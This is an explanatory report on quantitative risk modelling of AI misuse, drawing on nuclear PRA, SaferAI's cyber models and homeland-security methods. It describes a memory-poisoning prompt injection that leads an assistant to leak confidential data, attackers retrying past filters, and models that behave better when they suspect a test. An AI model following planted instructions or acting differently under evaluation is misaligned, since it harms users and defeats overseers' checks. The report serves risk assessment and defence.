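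### A running example: ransomware against small firms

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A simple risk model of its use against small firms can follow the structure that Murray and colleagues use for misuse, which multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success:

expected loss per year = actors × attempts per actor × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × loss per success.

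The four probabilities are for breaking into the firm's network, gaining an administrator's powers there, disabling the backups, and locking the files. Each is conditional on success in the earlier steps. All the numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success at each step | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.021 | 0.041 |
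| Successful attacks per year | 42 | 246 |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected loss per year | $21 million | $123 million |

The initiating event is an attempted attack on a small firm. The model's boundary includes the attackers, all the AI models and tools available to them, and the firms' current defenses. The model holds those defenses fixed and excludes any change in the attackers' tactics. The final end state is money lost, and the number of successful attacks per year corresponds to core damage frequency.

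The uplift of about $102 million a year has three sources. If AI only made attackers better at the four steps, the loss would roughly double, to $41 million. The rest of the uplift comes from more attackers and more attempts, which together triple the number of attacks. A developer that tested only its AI model's hacking skills would have no evidence about that increase in attacks.

The example also shows how much harm an end state can exclude. No single attack in it costs anywhere near $1 billion, so none would be a catastrophe under California's law, even if the yearly total ran into billions. The comparison with a world without AI works only for misuse because, as Murray and colleagues note, there is no such baseline for an AI model that escapes human control.

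### A systematic search for AI hazards

Ransomware was an easy scenario to choose because criminals already use it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding less familiar dangers. It starts from the properties of the AI system, much as a nuclear analyst goes through a plant's equipment. Assessors apply the method using the paper's spreadsheet workbook, as follows.

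1. **Set the scope.** The assessors first choose how deep to go, from broad groups of properties down to individual ones. They then record the AI system's version, safeguards, intended uses and the period that the assessment covers.

2. **Choose a property, or "aspect".** There are four categories: capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as biochemistry; affordances, such as access to the internet; and impact domains, the parts of society or nature where harm could occur. Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, then individual hazards. The top three of these five levels are supposed to cover the whole field. The bottom two contain only examples, to which assessors must add their own, with the help of incident databases and catalogs of attack techniques.

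3. **Look for hazards around that aspect.** In "bottleneck analysis", the assessors hold everything else fixed, raise the one aspect to its highest plausible level, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at a legitimate job. The two can combine, as when a skilled planner misunderstands a safety rule. In deeper assessments they also check pairs of aspects for dangers that neither has alone.

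4. **Trace the path to harm.** A path has six elements: the original aspect, a hazard close to it, the intermediate steps, the mechanisms that spread or enlarge the danger between steps, a hazard close to the harm, and the part of society or nature that suffers. In one of the framework's examples, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its store of information. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the assistant stores it, and a later routine question brings it up again. The assistant follows the instructions and sends confidential data to a stranger. Assessors can trace a path forward from the aspect or backward from the harm.

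5. **Estimate severity and likelihood.** Severity has six levels, up to global catastrophe. Likelihood has nine bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. The assessors estimate the steps separately, allow for dependence between them, and choose a band for the whole path. The workbook then converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

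6. **Fill in the report card.** It gives the highest risk level found in each group of aspects and the highest overall. When members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, the highest estimate stands.

The search leads assessors to consider combinations that a list of past incidents would not suggest, and it produces a written reason for each judgment, which a peer reviewer could check. When the paper appeared, however, the workbook was still in its first user tests and full case studies were only planned, so it is not known whether two teams would find the same hazards in the same AI system.

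The report card's use of the maximum is a bigger departure from nuclear practice, where the core damage frequency is a sum across accident scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that many minor scenarios would not dilute a serious one. That is a good reason to avoid an average, but a sum would not dilute it either. Under a maximum, a hundred scenarios at level 6 produce the same headline level as one. The result also depends on how finely the assessors divide their scenarios. A scenario with a 1 in 5 chance belongs in the top likelihood band, but if it is split into ten variants with a 1 in 50 chance each, they all fall below that band. A developer could lower its headline level by splitting scenarios, without making anything safer. The report card is a good guide to where the worst dangers lie, but it is not a substitute for a total.

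### A list with no natural end

Assessors have to decide when to stop searching, however good the search is. In the Wisakanto framework, the stopping criterion depends on the aspect and the information available, and assessors record why they think they have searched enough. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criterion anywhere in the field for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, which has the best catalogs of attacks. Four functions protect a reactor core, but no similarly short list of functions would, if preserved, rule out most serious harm from a general-purpose AI model. Such a model can write software, give medical advice and negotiate contracts, and its users keep finding new uses for it.

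In practice, analysts model only some of the possible scenarios. For cybercrime alone, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack method into 560 possible scenarios. They kept a small number, mainly those that were common in the past or seemed plausible, plus some new ones that AI might make possible. Leaving out scenarios can make a risk estimate too low, and participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on the risk.

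A sum over some of the scenarios is sure to be below the true total only if the individual estimates are not too high and the scenarios do not overlap. An analyst who overestimates the ransomware loss by a factor of ten may end up above the true total for all cybercrime. Still, omitting scenarios lowers the estimate, and it probably lowers the estimate with AI more than the one without, because past incidents are a fair guide to what criminals do without AI but a poor guide to attacks that only AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They defend it for twelve-month forecasts because they expect entirely new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total over that period, a reason that is weaker for longer forecasts.

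Developers could respond by using classes of scenario so broad that they cover every possibility. For example, they could classify harms by whether somebody intended them and whether the AI model was running under its developer's control. Completeness is easy to achieve this way, but the frequencies of such broad classes are hard to estimate. An expert can form some view of how often criminals disable backups, but hardly any of how often "unintended harm under the developer's control" occurs. Broad classes are still useful for organizing the specific scenarios, because a class with no scenarios in it is easy to notice.

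Working backward from harms is more promising, because there are fewer kinds of catastrophe than ways to use an AI model. To kill thousands of people with a pathogen, somebody has to obtain it, produce enough of it and release it, whatever mix of AI models and laboratory skills they use. A risk model built around those steps can cover attackers the analyst never imagined, just as a fault tree for loss of cooling water covers jellyfish blocking the intake. The approach works less well for slow or indirect harms. For example, nobody can list the steps that must precede a gradual loss of human control over important decisions.

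Two teams could also search for scenarios independently and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many animals appear in both of two samples. If each team finds 40 scenarios and 32 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. Together the teams have found 48, so about two are missing. If only 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 160 and about 90 are missing. The calculation assumes that each scenario is equally easy to find and that the teams do not think alike. AI safety researchers tend to read the same papers, so the real number of missing scenarios would probably be higher than the estimate.

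Finally, a developer can account for omissions by adding a "leak" term to the risk model, which is the probability that a step succeeds by some route the analyst left out. Suppose an attacker can enter a small firm's network with a stolen password, which works with probability 0.25, or through outdated software, which works with probability 0.17. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.75 × 0.83, or about 0.38. This is the figure for the first step in the running example. Adding a leak of 0.05 raises it to 1 − 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.83, or about 0.41, and raises the yearly loss without AI from $21 million to about $22 million. Murray and colleagues describe the leak term but set it to zero for simplicity, and they do not claim to include every path.

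A risk model can also omit whole scenarios, and the allowance for these has to be applied to the total estimate. Where there are good records, analysts can base the allowance on the losses that earlier scenarios missed. If last year's scenarios accounted for only three quarters of the losses that insurers recorded, they could divide this year's estimate of $21 million by 0.75 to get $28 million. Catastrophes caused by AI have no such record, so the allowance for them would be a judgment. Peer reviewers could at least ask for the reasons behind it and compare it with other developers' allowances.

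## Getting numbers without failure records

In the running example, an attacker with AI has a 0.45 chance of success at each step, and that number is invented. A nuclear analyst would take most such numbers from records.

### What pooled records can support

Nuclear plants regularly test their pumps, valves and backup generators and report failures to shared databases. An analyst can therefore estimate the failure rate of a common component from thousands of tests at many plants. The analyst then updates this estimate with the history of the plant being studied, using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

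Suppose the pooled records show that a diesel generator fails once in 100 starts. Plants differ, so the analyst gives this figure only modest weight, as if it came from 2 failures in 200 starts. If this plant's generators have failed 3 times in 100 starts, the updated estimate is (2 + 3) / (200 + 100), or 1 in 60. The estimate moves only part of the way toward the plant's own rate of 3 in 100 because that rate is based on so few failures.

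There are no such records for catastrophes caused by AI. An analyst can still calculate a rate from the absence of events, usually starting from the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption for someone who knows almost nothing in advance. After *n* events in *T* years of exposure, the estimated rate is (*n* + 0.5) / *T*. With no events it is 0.5 / *T*, so supporting an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year takes

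*T* = 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000 event-free years.

The analyst would need about 19,000 event-free years to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 per year. A developer that has offered AI models to the public for four years without a catastrophe can support an estimate of 1 in 8 per year. Pooling five such developers lowers the estimate to 1 in 40, but only if the AI models of four years ago are good evidence about today's, which is hard to believe.

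Nuclear analysts estimate the chance of core damage by combining estimates for parts that fail often. This method helps less with AI because many of the steps that lead to harm also lack records. For example, criminals don't publish their failed attacks, and victims often don't report the successful ones.

### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, developed the method used in the running example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack in six steps.

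1. They chose the scenarios with four cybersecurity experts.
2. They broke each scenario down into the factors that the running example uses. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network.
3. They estimated each of these factors for a world without useful AI, mostly from industry and government reports, and an outside expert reviewed each risk model.
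4. They picked "key risk indicators", which are measurements of an AI model that could show how useful it would be to an attacker.
5. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on those indicators.
6. A computer drew a value for every factor at random from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

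For ransomware attacks on small firms, the third step gave an estimate of ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to roughly $100 million of damage a year without AI. The records behind these figures are poor. Published averages for ransom payments, for example, ranged from about $550,000 to $2.7 million.

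As indicators, the researchers considered more than 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models, and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws from programs that pay outsiders to find them. Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks, though the two are sometimes only loosely related. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the researchers tied the size of the ransom to Cybench, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker can lock files.

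| Attacker | Attack | Estimated harm with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Invoice fraud by email | Up, by the largest factor |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with purchased passwords | Up |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for passwords to sell | Up |
| Gang of about ten professionals | Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Up |
| Gang of about ten professionals | Ransomware against a small firm | Up |
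| Gang of about ten professionals | Ransomware against a large firm | Down |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a regional power company | Up |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a multistate power company | Up |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Down |

The estimates were higher still for an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The main factor behind the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

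### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They worked only on ransomware against small firms. For each factor, they read a description of a benchmark task, imagined an AI model that could solve that task and all easier ones, and estimated what attackers with full access to the model would achieve. Each answer consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert had to give 50 such answers, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. The experts then compared their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, and answered everything again. The process took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

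One expert put a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. The experts disagreed far more about amounts, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their reasons were often more useful than their numbers. Some expected AI to bring in new attackers, while others replied that the main barrier is getting accepted by a ransomware group, a claim that a reviewer can investigate. One such group asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

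Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists. For comparison, they also had these simulated experts estimate the small-firm scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away, but their estimates of amounts were up to 70 percent lower. Because such differences multiply, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more, despite the close agreement on probabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, since it uses an AI model to assess the same kind of system, and that a more capable model might slant its answers.

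The two decreases in the table come from simulated experts and may be partly due to arithmetic. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For amounts, SaferAI calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. With a best guess of 10, a range from 5 to 100 gives a mean of about 24, while a range from 5 to 20 gives about 11. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that AI had made these attackers less dangerous.

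### Benchmarks that ran out

When SaferAI made its estimates in late 2025, an AI model that could solve all of Cybench was hypothetical, and the best score the researchers used was about 55 percent. By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks Anthropic gave it, each on the first attempt, according to *Section 3* of an online digest of its system card. AI World reports that Anthropic had already called Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

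If a risk model bases its estimates on a benchmark, those estimates stop changing once AI models reach the top score. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, improved modestly on other cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But the factors that SaferAI tied to Cybench could not have changed, because earlier models had already reached its top score.

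Harder tests may also soon become too easy. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues welcomed the UK AI Security Institute's "cyber ranges", simulated networks for AI models to attack, as closer to real conditions. Mythos has already completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, which most current tests lack.

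### A laboratory check on uplift

Another way to estimate uplift is to run a trial in which some people get an AI model and others don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in synthetic biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

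Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Other results suggested a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

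This partly checks a risk model, since an analyst who had assumed that the AI of mid-2025 made novices ten times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task would have to revise that number. In the computer tests in Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift*, however, novices with AI consistently beat a group that had only internet search, and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The two studies differ in several ways, but a developer that infers laboratory uplift from computer tests will probably overestimate it.

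The trial leaves most of the risk model unchecked. It did not measure how many people would try to build a weapon, and it tested only novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift for experts matters more and will come first. The result is also dated. In one core task, the AI models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Murray and colleagues, in their methodology paper, preferred benchmarks to trials partly because a trial's results apply only to the AI models tested and soon become obsolete. They are right about trials, but benchmarks can also become obsolete quickly, and Cybench was of little use within months.

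### How earthquake analysts grade expert judgment

Nuclear analysts sometimes lack data too. A plant may have to withstand an earthquake larger than any on record near the site, so analysts have to rely partly on experts to estimate how often one would occur. In the 1980s two large studies of the eastern United States, one for the NRC and one for the power industry, produced very different estimates for some of the same plants. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which investigated the discrepancy, concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls were in how analysts gather and combine expert opinion, more than in the earth science.

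The committee defined four levels of study, which analysts still use. At Level 1, a small team reads the literature and forms a judgment. At Level 2, the team also consults specialists. At Level 3, the specialists present data and defend competing theories in a series of workshops, and a review panel observes the whole process. At Level 4, several experts each produce their own assessment, and a facilitator combines them. The higher levels can take years and cost millions of dollars, so analysts use them where the hazard is disputed or the stakes are high. At every level, the aim is to represent the full range of technically defensible views, not just to average the participants' opinions.

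SaferAI's exercise had a workshop, as a Level 3 study does, but no independent panel followed it, and nobody was assigned to represent the 34 experts who did not take part. AI developers could adopt a similar scale, in which one analyst's reading of the literature might be enough for a minor factor, and the few factors that dominate the total would get workshops and a panel.

Seismologists have an advantage that such a scale would not provide. They can use records of small earthquakes to help estimate the frequency of large ones, because small earthquakes are common and frequency falls with size in a fairly regular way. Nobody has established a similar pattern for AI incidents.

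### When steps succeed together

SaferAI and the running example multiply the probabilities of the steps, which is correct only if each probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps. Suppose an expert instead gives the average success rate over all attempts, 0.45 for each of the four steps. If the steps are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.45⁴, or 0.041. If they are fully dependent, so that an attacker who gets through the first step always gets through the rest, the probability is 0.45. The expert's four numbers are the same in both cases, but full dependence raises the estimate elevenfold, from 246 successful attacks a year to 2,700, and the yearly loss from $123 million to $1.35 billion.

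The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of all small firms have poor defenses and half have good ones, and attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.8 against the first group and 0.1 against the second. The average at each step is still 0.45, but an attempt's overall chance of success is (0.8⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2, or about 0.205, five times the figure for independent steps. AI can link the steps in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

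Dependence also affects the estimate of uplift. In the running example, AI raises the chance of success at each step from 0.38 to 0.45. This roughly doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds if the steps are independent, but raises it by less than a fifth if they are fully dependent. A developer that wrongly assumes independence may therefore understate the risk and overstate the proportional effect of AI on attackers' skill.

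SaferAI asks its experts to condition each step on success in the previous one. In principle this accounts for dependence between steps, but at each step the experts have to picture only the firms whose defenses have already failed. A more explicit method is to add the shared cause to the risk model, as in the split between well and poorly defended firms, and estimate every step separately for each group. Nuclear analysts can estimate the effect of shared causes from records of machines that failed together. AI analysts would have to ask experts, and the number of questions grows quickly, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Most current AI risk models simply assume independence, according to Jackson and colleagues, who warn that extra terms for dependence may add more uncertainty than they remove. A developer could at least report the total at both extremes of dependence.

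### Asking for the total instead

Some critics of SaferAI's method would drop the decomposition and ask cybersecurity experts directly how much harm a given AI model will do in a year. Experts can allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out. More criminals will attempt attacks if they become more profitable, and firms will spend more on defense and governments may intervene if losses grow. Experts who have used an AI model also know much more about it than which benchmark tasks it can solve. If experts agree on all the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the analyst combined the answers, and the published estimate doesn't show this disagreement.

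SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts interpret even these differently. Asked a broad question, each expert might have a different scenario in mind without anyone noticing. The researchers cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers, but they admit that putting the parts back together may cancel the gain. In their methodology paper, they also concede to their critics that splitting up a step forces the analyst to name specific routes, and so to miss some that an expert would have allowed for without naming them.

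The critics may well be right about accuracy, but decomposition also helps regulators because outsiders can audit it. A reviewer who thinks $123 million is too low can work out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the quality of firms' backups, and then look for evidence. With only the experts' total, the reviewer can do little except consult other experts. WASH-1400 is a good precedent, because its event trees remained useful after the NRC disowned its overall estimate.

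A developer could also do both, by asking experts for the total before they see the risk model and then comparing the two figures. If the experts' median were $500 million and the risk model gave $123 million, the developer would have to explain the difference, and might well find a missing factor.

### Checking a risk model before the accident

Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues note that waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the risk model. Analysts can still test parts of the model.

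One way to test an estimate is to use it to calculate a figure someone else has measured. SaferAI's baseline implies that each ransomware gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member. If everyone in the business earned about that much, worldwide ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The two totals are close enough that a tenfold error in the baseline is unlikely, although errors in the separate factors could cancel out.

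Another test is to plant mistakes. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review. They had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it is easy enough to repeat with others.

Analysts can also vary each input and see whether the ranking of the factors stays the same. A stable ranking shows that the risk model is robust to errors in its inputs, but the model itself could still be wrong.

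Developers can check their risk estimates for common harms against real outcomes. If a developer predicts that AI will increase ransomware losses tenfold and the next year's statistics show no change, its risk model needs revision. A correct ransomware forecast would be weaker evidence for the developer's estimates for biological weapons, which depend on different experts, different steps and much less data.

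## Modeling attackers and AI models that adapt

A ransomware forecast can also fail because criminals respond to the defenses that people build with its help. Equipment does not respond in this way. A pump's failure rate depends on its design, age, maintenance and working conditions, so if a safety analysis persuades a plant's owner to install a second pump, the first will not start failing more often. But a saboteur who finds out about the second pump can plan to destroy both, or look for an easier target.

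Equipment records are therefore a poor guide to sabotage. In the illustrative plant, core damage is rare because a power cut, a backup failure and a slow repair seldom coincide. Attackers could cut the power lines, disable both generators and block the repair crews' route on the same night.

### How the nuclear industry deals with sabotage

The nuclear PRA standard excludes deliberate attacks. ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers equipment failures, fires, floods, earthquakes, high winds and other hazards. It explicitly excludes only accidents that result from "purposeful human-induced security threats", such as sabotage and terrorism. The standard for reactors that use coolants other than ordinary water has the same exclusion, according to an extract on GlobalSpec. The checks that make a plant owner's estimate credible have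 therefore never been tested on attacks by an intelligent opponent. Misuse is a large part of the risk from AI, and for that part developers can use nuclear PRA's methods but have no record of regulators relying on the results.

For plant security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead describes a hypothetical attacking force, called the design basis threat, that every plant must be able to defeat. The design basis threat has been in the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, and the agency revises the description when the threats change. The current text, in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and know which equipment to destroy. They may come in several groups from several directions, with help from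 an insider who disables alarms or joins the fighting. The threat also includes truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The public text omits the number of attackers.

A nuclear plant's owner identifies its "target sets", the groups of equipment attackers would have to destroy together to cause a dangerous release. Barriers, alarms and armed guards protect these sets, and the guards practice against mock attackers in "force-on-force" exercises. None of this requires estimating how often terrorists attack nuclear plants, which would be difficult because there are hardly any data. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can still help, because its event trees and fault trees show which combinations of failures lead to core damage. *Augmenting Probabilistic Risk Assessment With Malevolent Initiators* proposes adding scenarios that begin with a malicious act to existing PRAs, and using them alongside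 the usual security assessments.

This approach protects a plant only against the attackers in the description. The version that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 2007 covered attacks by land, by water and over the internet but not from the air, World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported. Regulators can also change how much proof they require. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed keeping the design basis threat but dropping the minimum of ten armed responders per site. It would also halve the number of tactical drills to two a year and have each guard join a force-on-force exercise every three years instead of every year. Plants would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance", though the commission has regarded the two as equivalent since 2016.

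The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Edwin Lyman, quoted in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), says the package's clear objective is "simply to save reactor owners money". The two sides can debate the savings in dollars, but the design basis threat provides no estimate of how much the risk of a successful attack would change.

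### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Homeland Security had to divide its money among many possible targets. Several of the methods for setting such priorities used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula can misdirect spending, because it leaves out the correlations between its terms. Attackers prefer targets that are vulnerable and valuable to them, so any change in vulnerability also changes the threat.

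Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 100 attempts a year to extort money from a group of firms, and can get in with stolen passwords or through outdated software. Stolen passwords work more often, so all the criminals use them. Both routes bring in the same ransom, but a break-in through outdated software spreads further and costs the victim $0.8 million, compared with $0.5 million for one with a stolen password. The firms can spend a fixed security budget in three ways.

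| Where the budget goes | Success rate, passwords | Success rate, software | Yearly loss if attackers do not switch | Yearly loss if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.25 | 0.17 | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Passwords | 0.05 | 0.17 | $2.5 million | $13.6 million |
| Software | 0.25 | 0.03 | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Half to each | 0.15 | 0.10 | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

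Splitting the firms' security budget between passwords and outdated software is best, because it leaves attackers no better route to switch to. An analyst who assumes attackers won't adapt will recommend spending everything on passwords. The criminals would then do better by exploiting outdated software, and the firms would lose more than if they had spent nothing.

Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attackers' best response to each possible defense and then chooses the defense that does best given those responses. The last column of the table is a very small model of this kind. One counterexample is enough to show that the formula cannot be trusted to rank defenses, though supporters of conventional methods fairly object that such toy examples do not prove that two-level models would work for a whole country. Some criminals know only one trade and will not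 switch. In this example, splitting the budget is the better choice if more than about 45 percent of criminals would switch, and investigators could look for evidence about that share.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress had requested, was milder. Its committee found the department's analysis of natural disasters mature but said its analysis of other dangers needed substantial improvement. The committee kept the three components but wrote risk as f(T, V, C), a function that need not be their product, because multiplying them assumes they are independent, and in terrorism they are not. It also told the department to develop a strong capability in social science, which makes sense if the hardest term to estimate depends on what people decide to do.

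SaferAI's cyber risk models have the same form as the department's formula, with the number of attackers and their attempts as the threat. Murray and colleagues let AI change all the factors, and they also look for "target uplift", where AI lets attackers go after larger or better defended victims. But their mapping from test scores to factors is static. If a developer made its AI model useless for ransomware, the ransomware estimate would fall, but the invoice fraud estimate would not rise to account for criminals who switched from ransomware to invoice fraud.

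### What a developer could estimate instead

A developer can avoid predicting attackers' decisions by estimating the harm *conditional on an attempt*. In the running example, an attempt against a small firm causes an expected loss of about $10,000 without AI and $20,500 with it, whether there are 200 criminals or 2,000. These figures are useful for comparing two filters, or two versions of an AI model, against the same attackers. They don't measure yearly risk, and they leave out the rise in attempts. They can also shift when safeguards improve, because amateurs may give up first, and the remaining attempts are then more likely to succeed.

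Analysts could also model the attackers' choices explicitly, as Cox suggests. To do this, they need to know what the attackers want, what the attackers know about the defenses and which routes are open to them. Analysts can realistically learn this about ransomware gangs, who want money and whose past changes of tactics have left some evidence. It is much harder to learn about someone who wants to release a pathogen, because there have been so few such people and their aims have differed. A developer can use an explicit model to foresee that blocking one kind of request will push attackers toward another, but the model can't include a route that nobody has listed. When analysts have little evidence about how attackers switch routes, they could report the result with no switching and with complete switching, as in the table.

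Finally, a regulator could specify an adversary that the developer's safeguards must withstand, as the NRC does. The analogy is close for theft of an AI model's weights, since the developer is guarding something valuable against outsiders and disloyal staff. Murray and colleagues use a scale by Nevo and colleagues (2024) with five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. A regulator could name the class that a developer must be able to keep out, and hire a team with matching skills and resources to try to get in.

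Misuse of a public product fits the analogy less well. Attackers usually get one chance at a nuclear plant, but someone trying to get past an AI model's filters can easily try again. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the tries are independent, a person who tries 1,000 times has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, of succeeding at least once. The specification would therefore have to include the number of tries, the number of accounts and the time available, as well as the attacker's skill. It would also go out of date faster than the nuclear one, because attackers' AI tools keep improving.

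A developer that passes such a test has shown that its safeguards can stop the specified attacker, but not that stronger attackers are rare or what they would do if they got through. Touzet and colleagues found that all five safety-critical industries they studied combine firm requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for other events. For AI misuse, that could mean requiring safeguards to stop a specified attacker who attempts weight theft or seeks biological weapons, and making yearly estimates for common crimes such as fraud and ransomware.

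### When attackers can use another AI model

A developer's safeguards reduce risk less if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Some companies publish their AI models' weights, so attackers can run those models without filters or account checks and train them not to refuse. These open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by months.

In the running example, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.021 without AI and 0.041 with it. Suppose that an open-weight model is nearly as good as the developer's and gives attackers a 0.43 chance at each of the four steps, or 0.034 overall. If the developer's safeguards work perfectly, attackers will fall back on the open-weight model, and their chance of success will drop from 0.041 to 0.034 instead of to 0.021. The safeguards remove only about a third of the uplift, so a developer that took credit for removing all of it would overstate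 its contribution by a factor of three. The safeguards mainly delay the full uplift until an open-weight model matches the one they protect.

Developers could also abuse this reasoning. If three companies offer equally capable AI models with weak safeguards, each can correctly say that improving its own safeguards would achieve nothing because criminals would switch to the other two. All three would then report a negligible contribution to the risk, although together they account for the whole uplift. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the total harm that people do with a developer's AI model and the harm that its safeguards would prevent after accounting for criminals who switch to other models.

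Substitution raises the risk estimate for a company that publishes its model's weights. Attackers blocked by other developers can switch to that model, and the company can't add a filter to copies they have already downloaded.

### AI models that recognize tests

An AI model can also adapt to the way people assess it. Jackson and colleagues note that the cybersecurity frameworks that risk models borrow from assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and do not account for AI systems as attackers in their own right. Nuclear analysts can use a pump's monthly tests to predict its performance in an accident if the conditions are similar. But an AI model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it can tell, or guess, that it is being tested. Researchers call such a model test-aware.

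Developers' system cards and tests by the UK AI Security Institute show that the newest AI models often consider in their written reasoning whether they are being tested. In some alignment tests in 2026, a model did so almost every time. The rates depend on how artificial the test looks, so they are hard to compare across developers. They also include only the suspicions that a model writes down.

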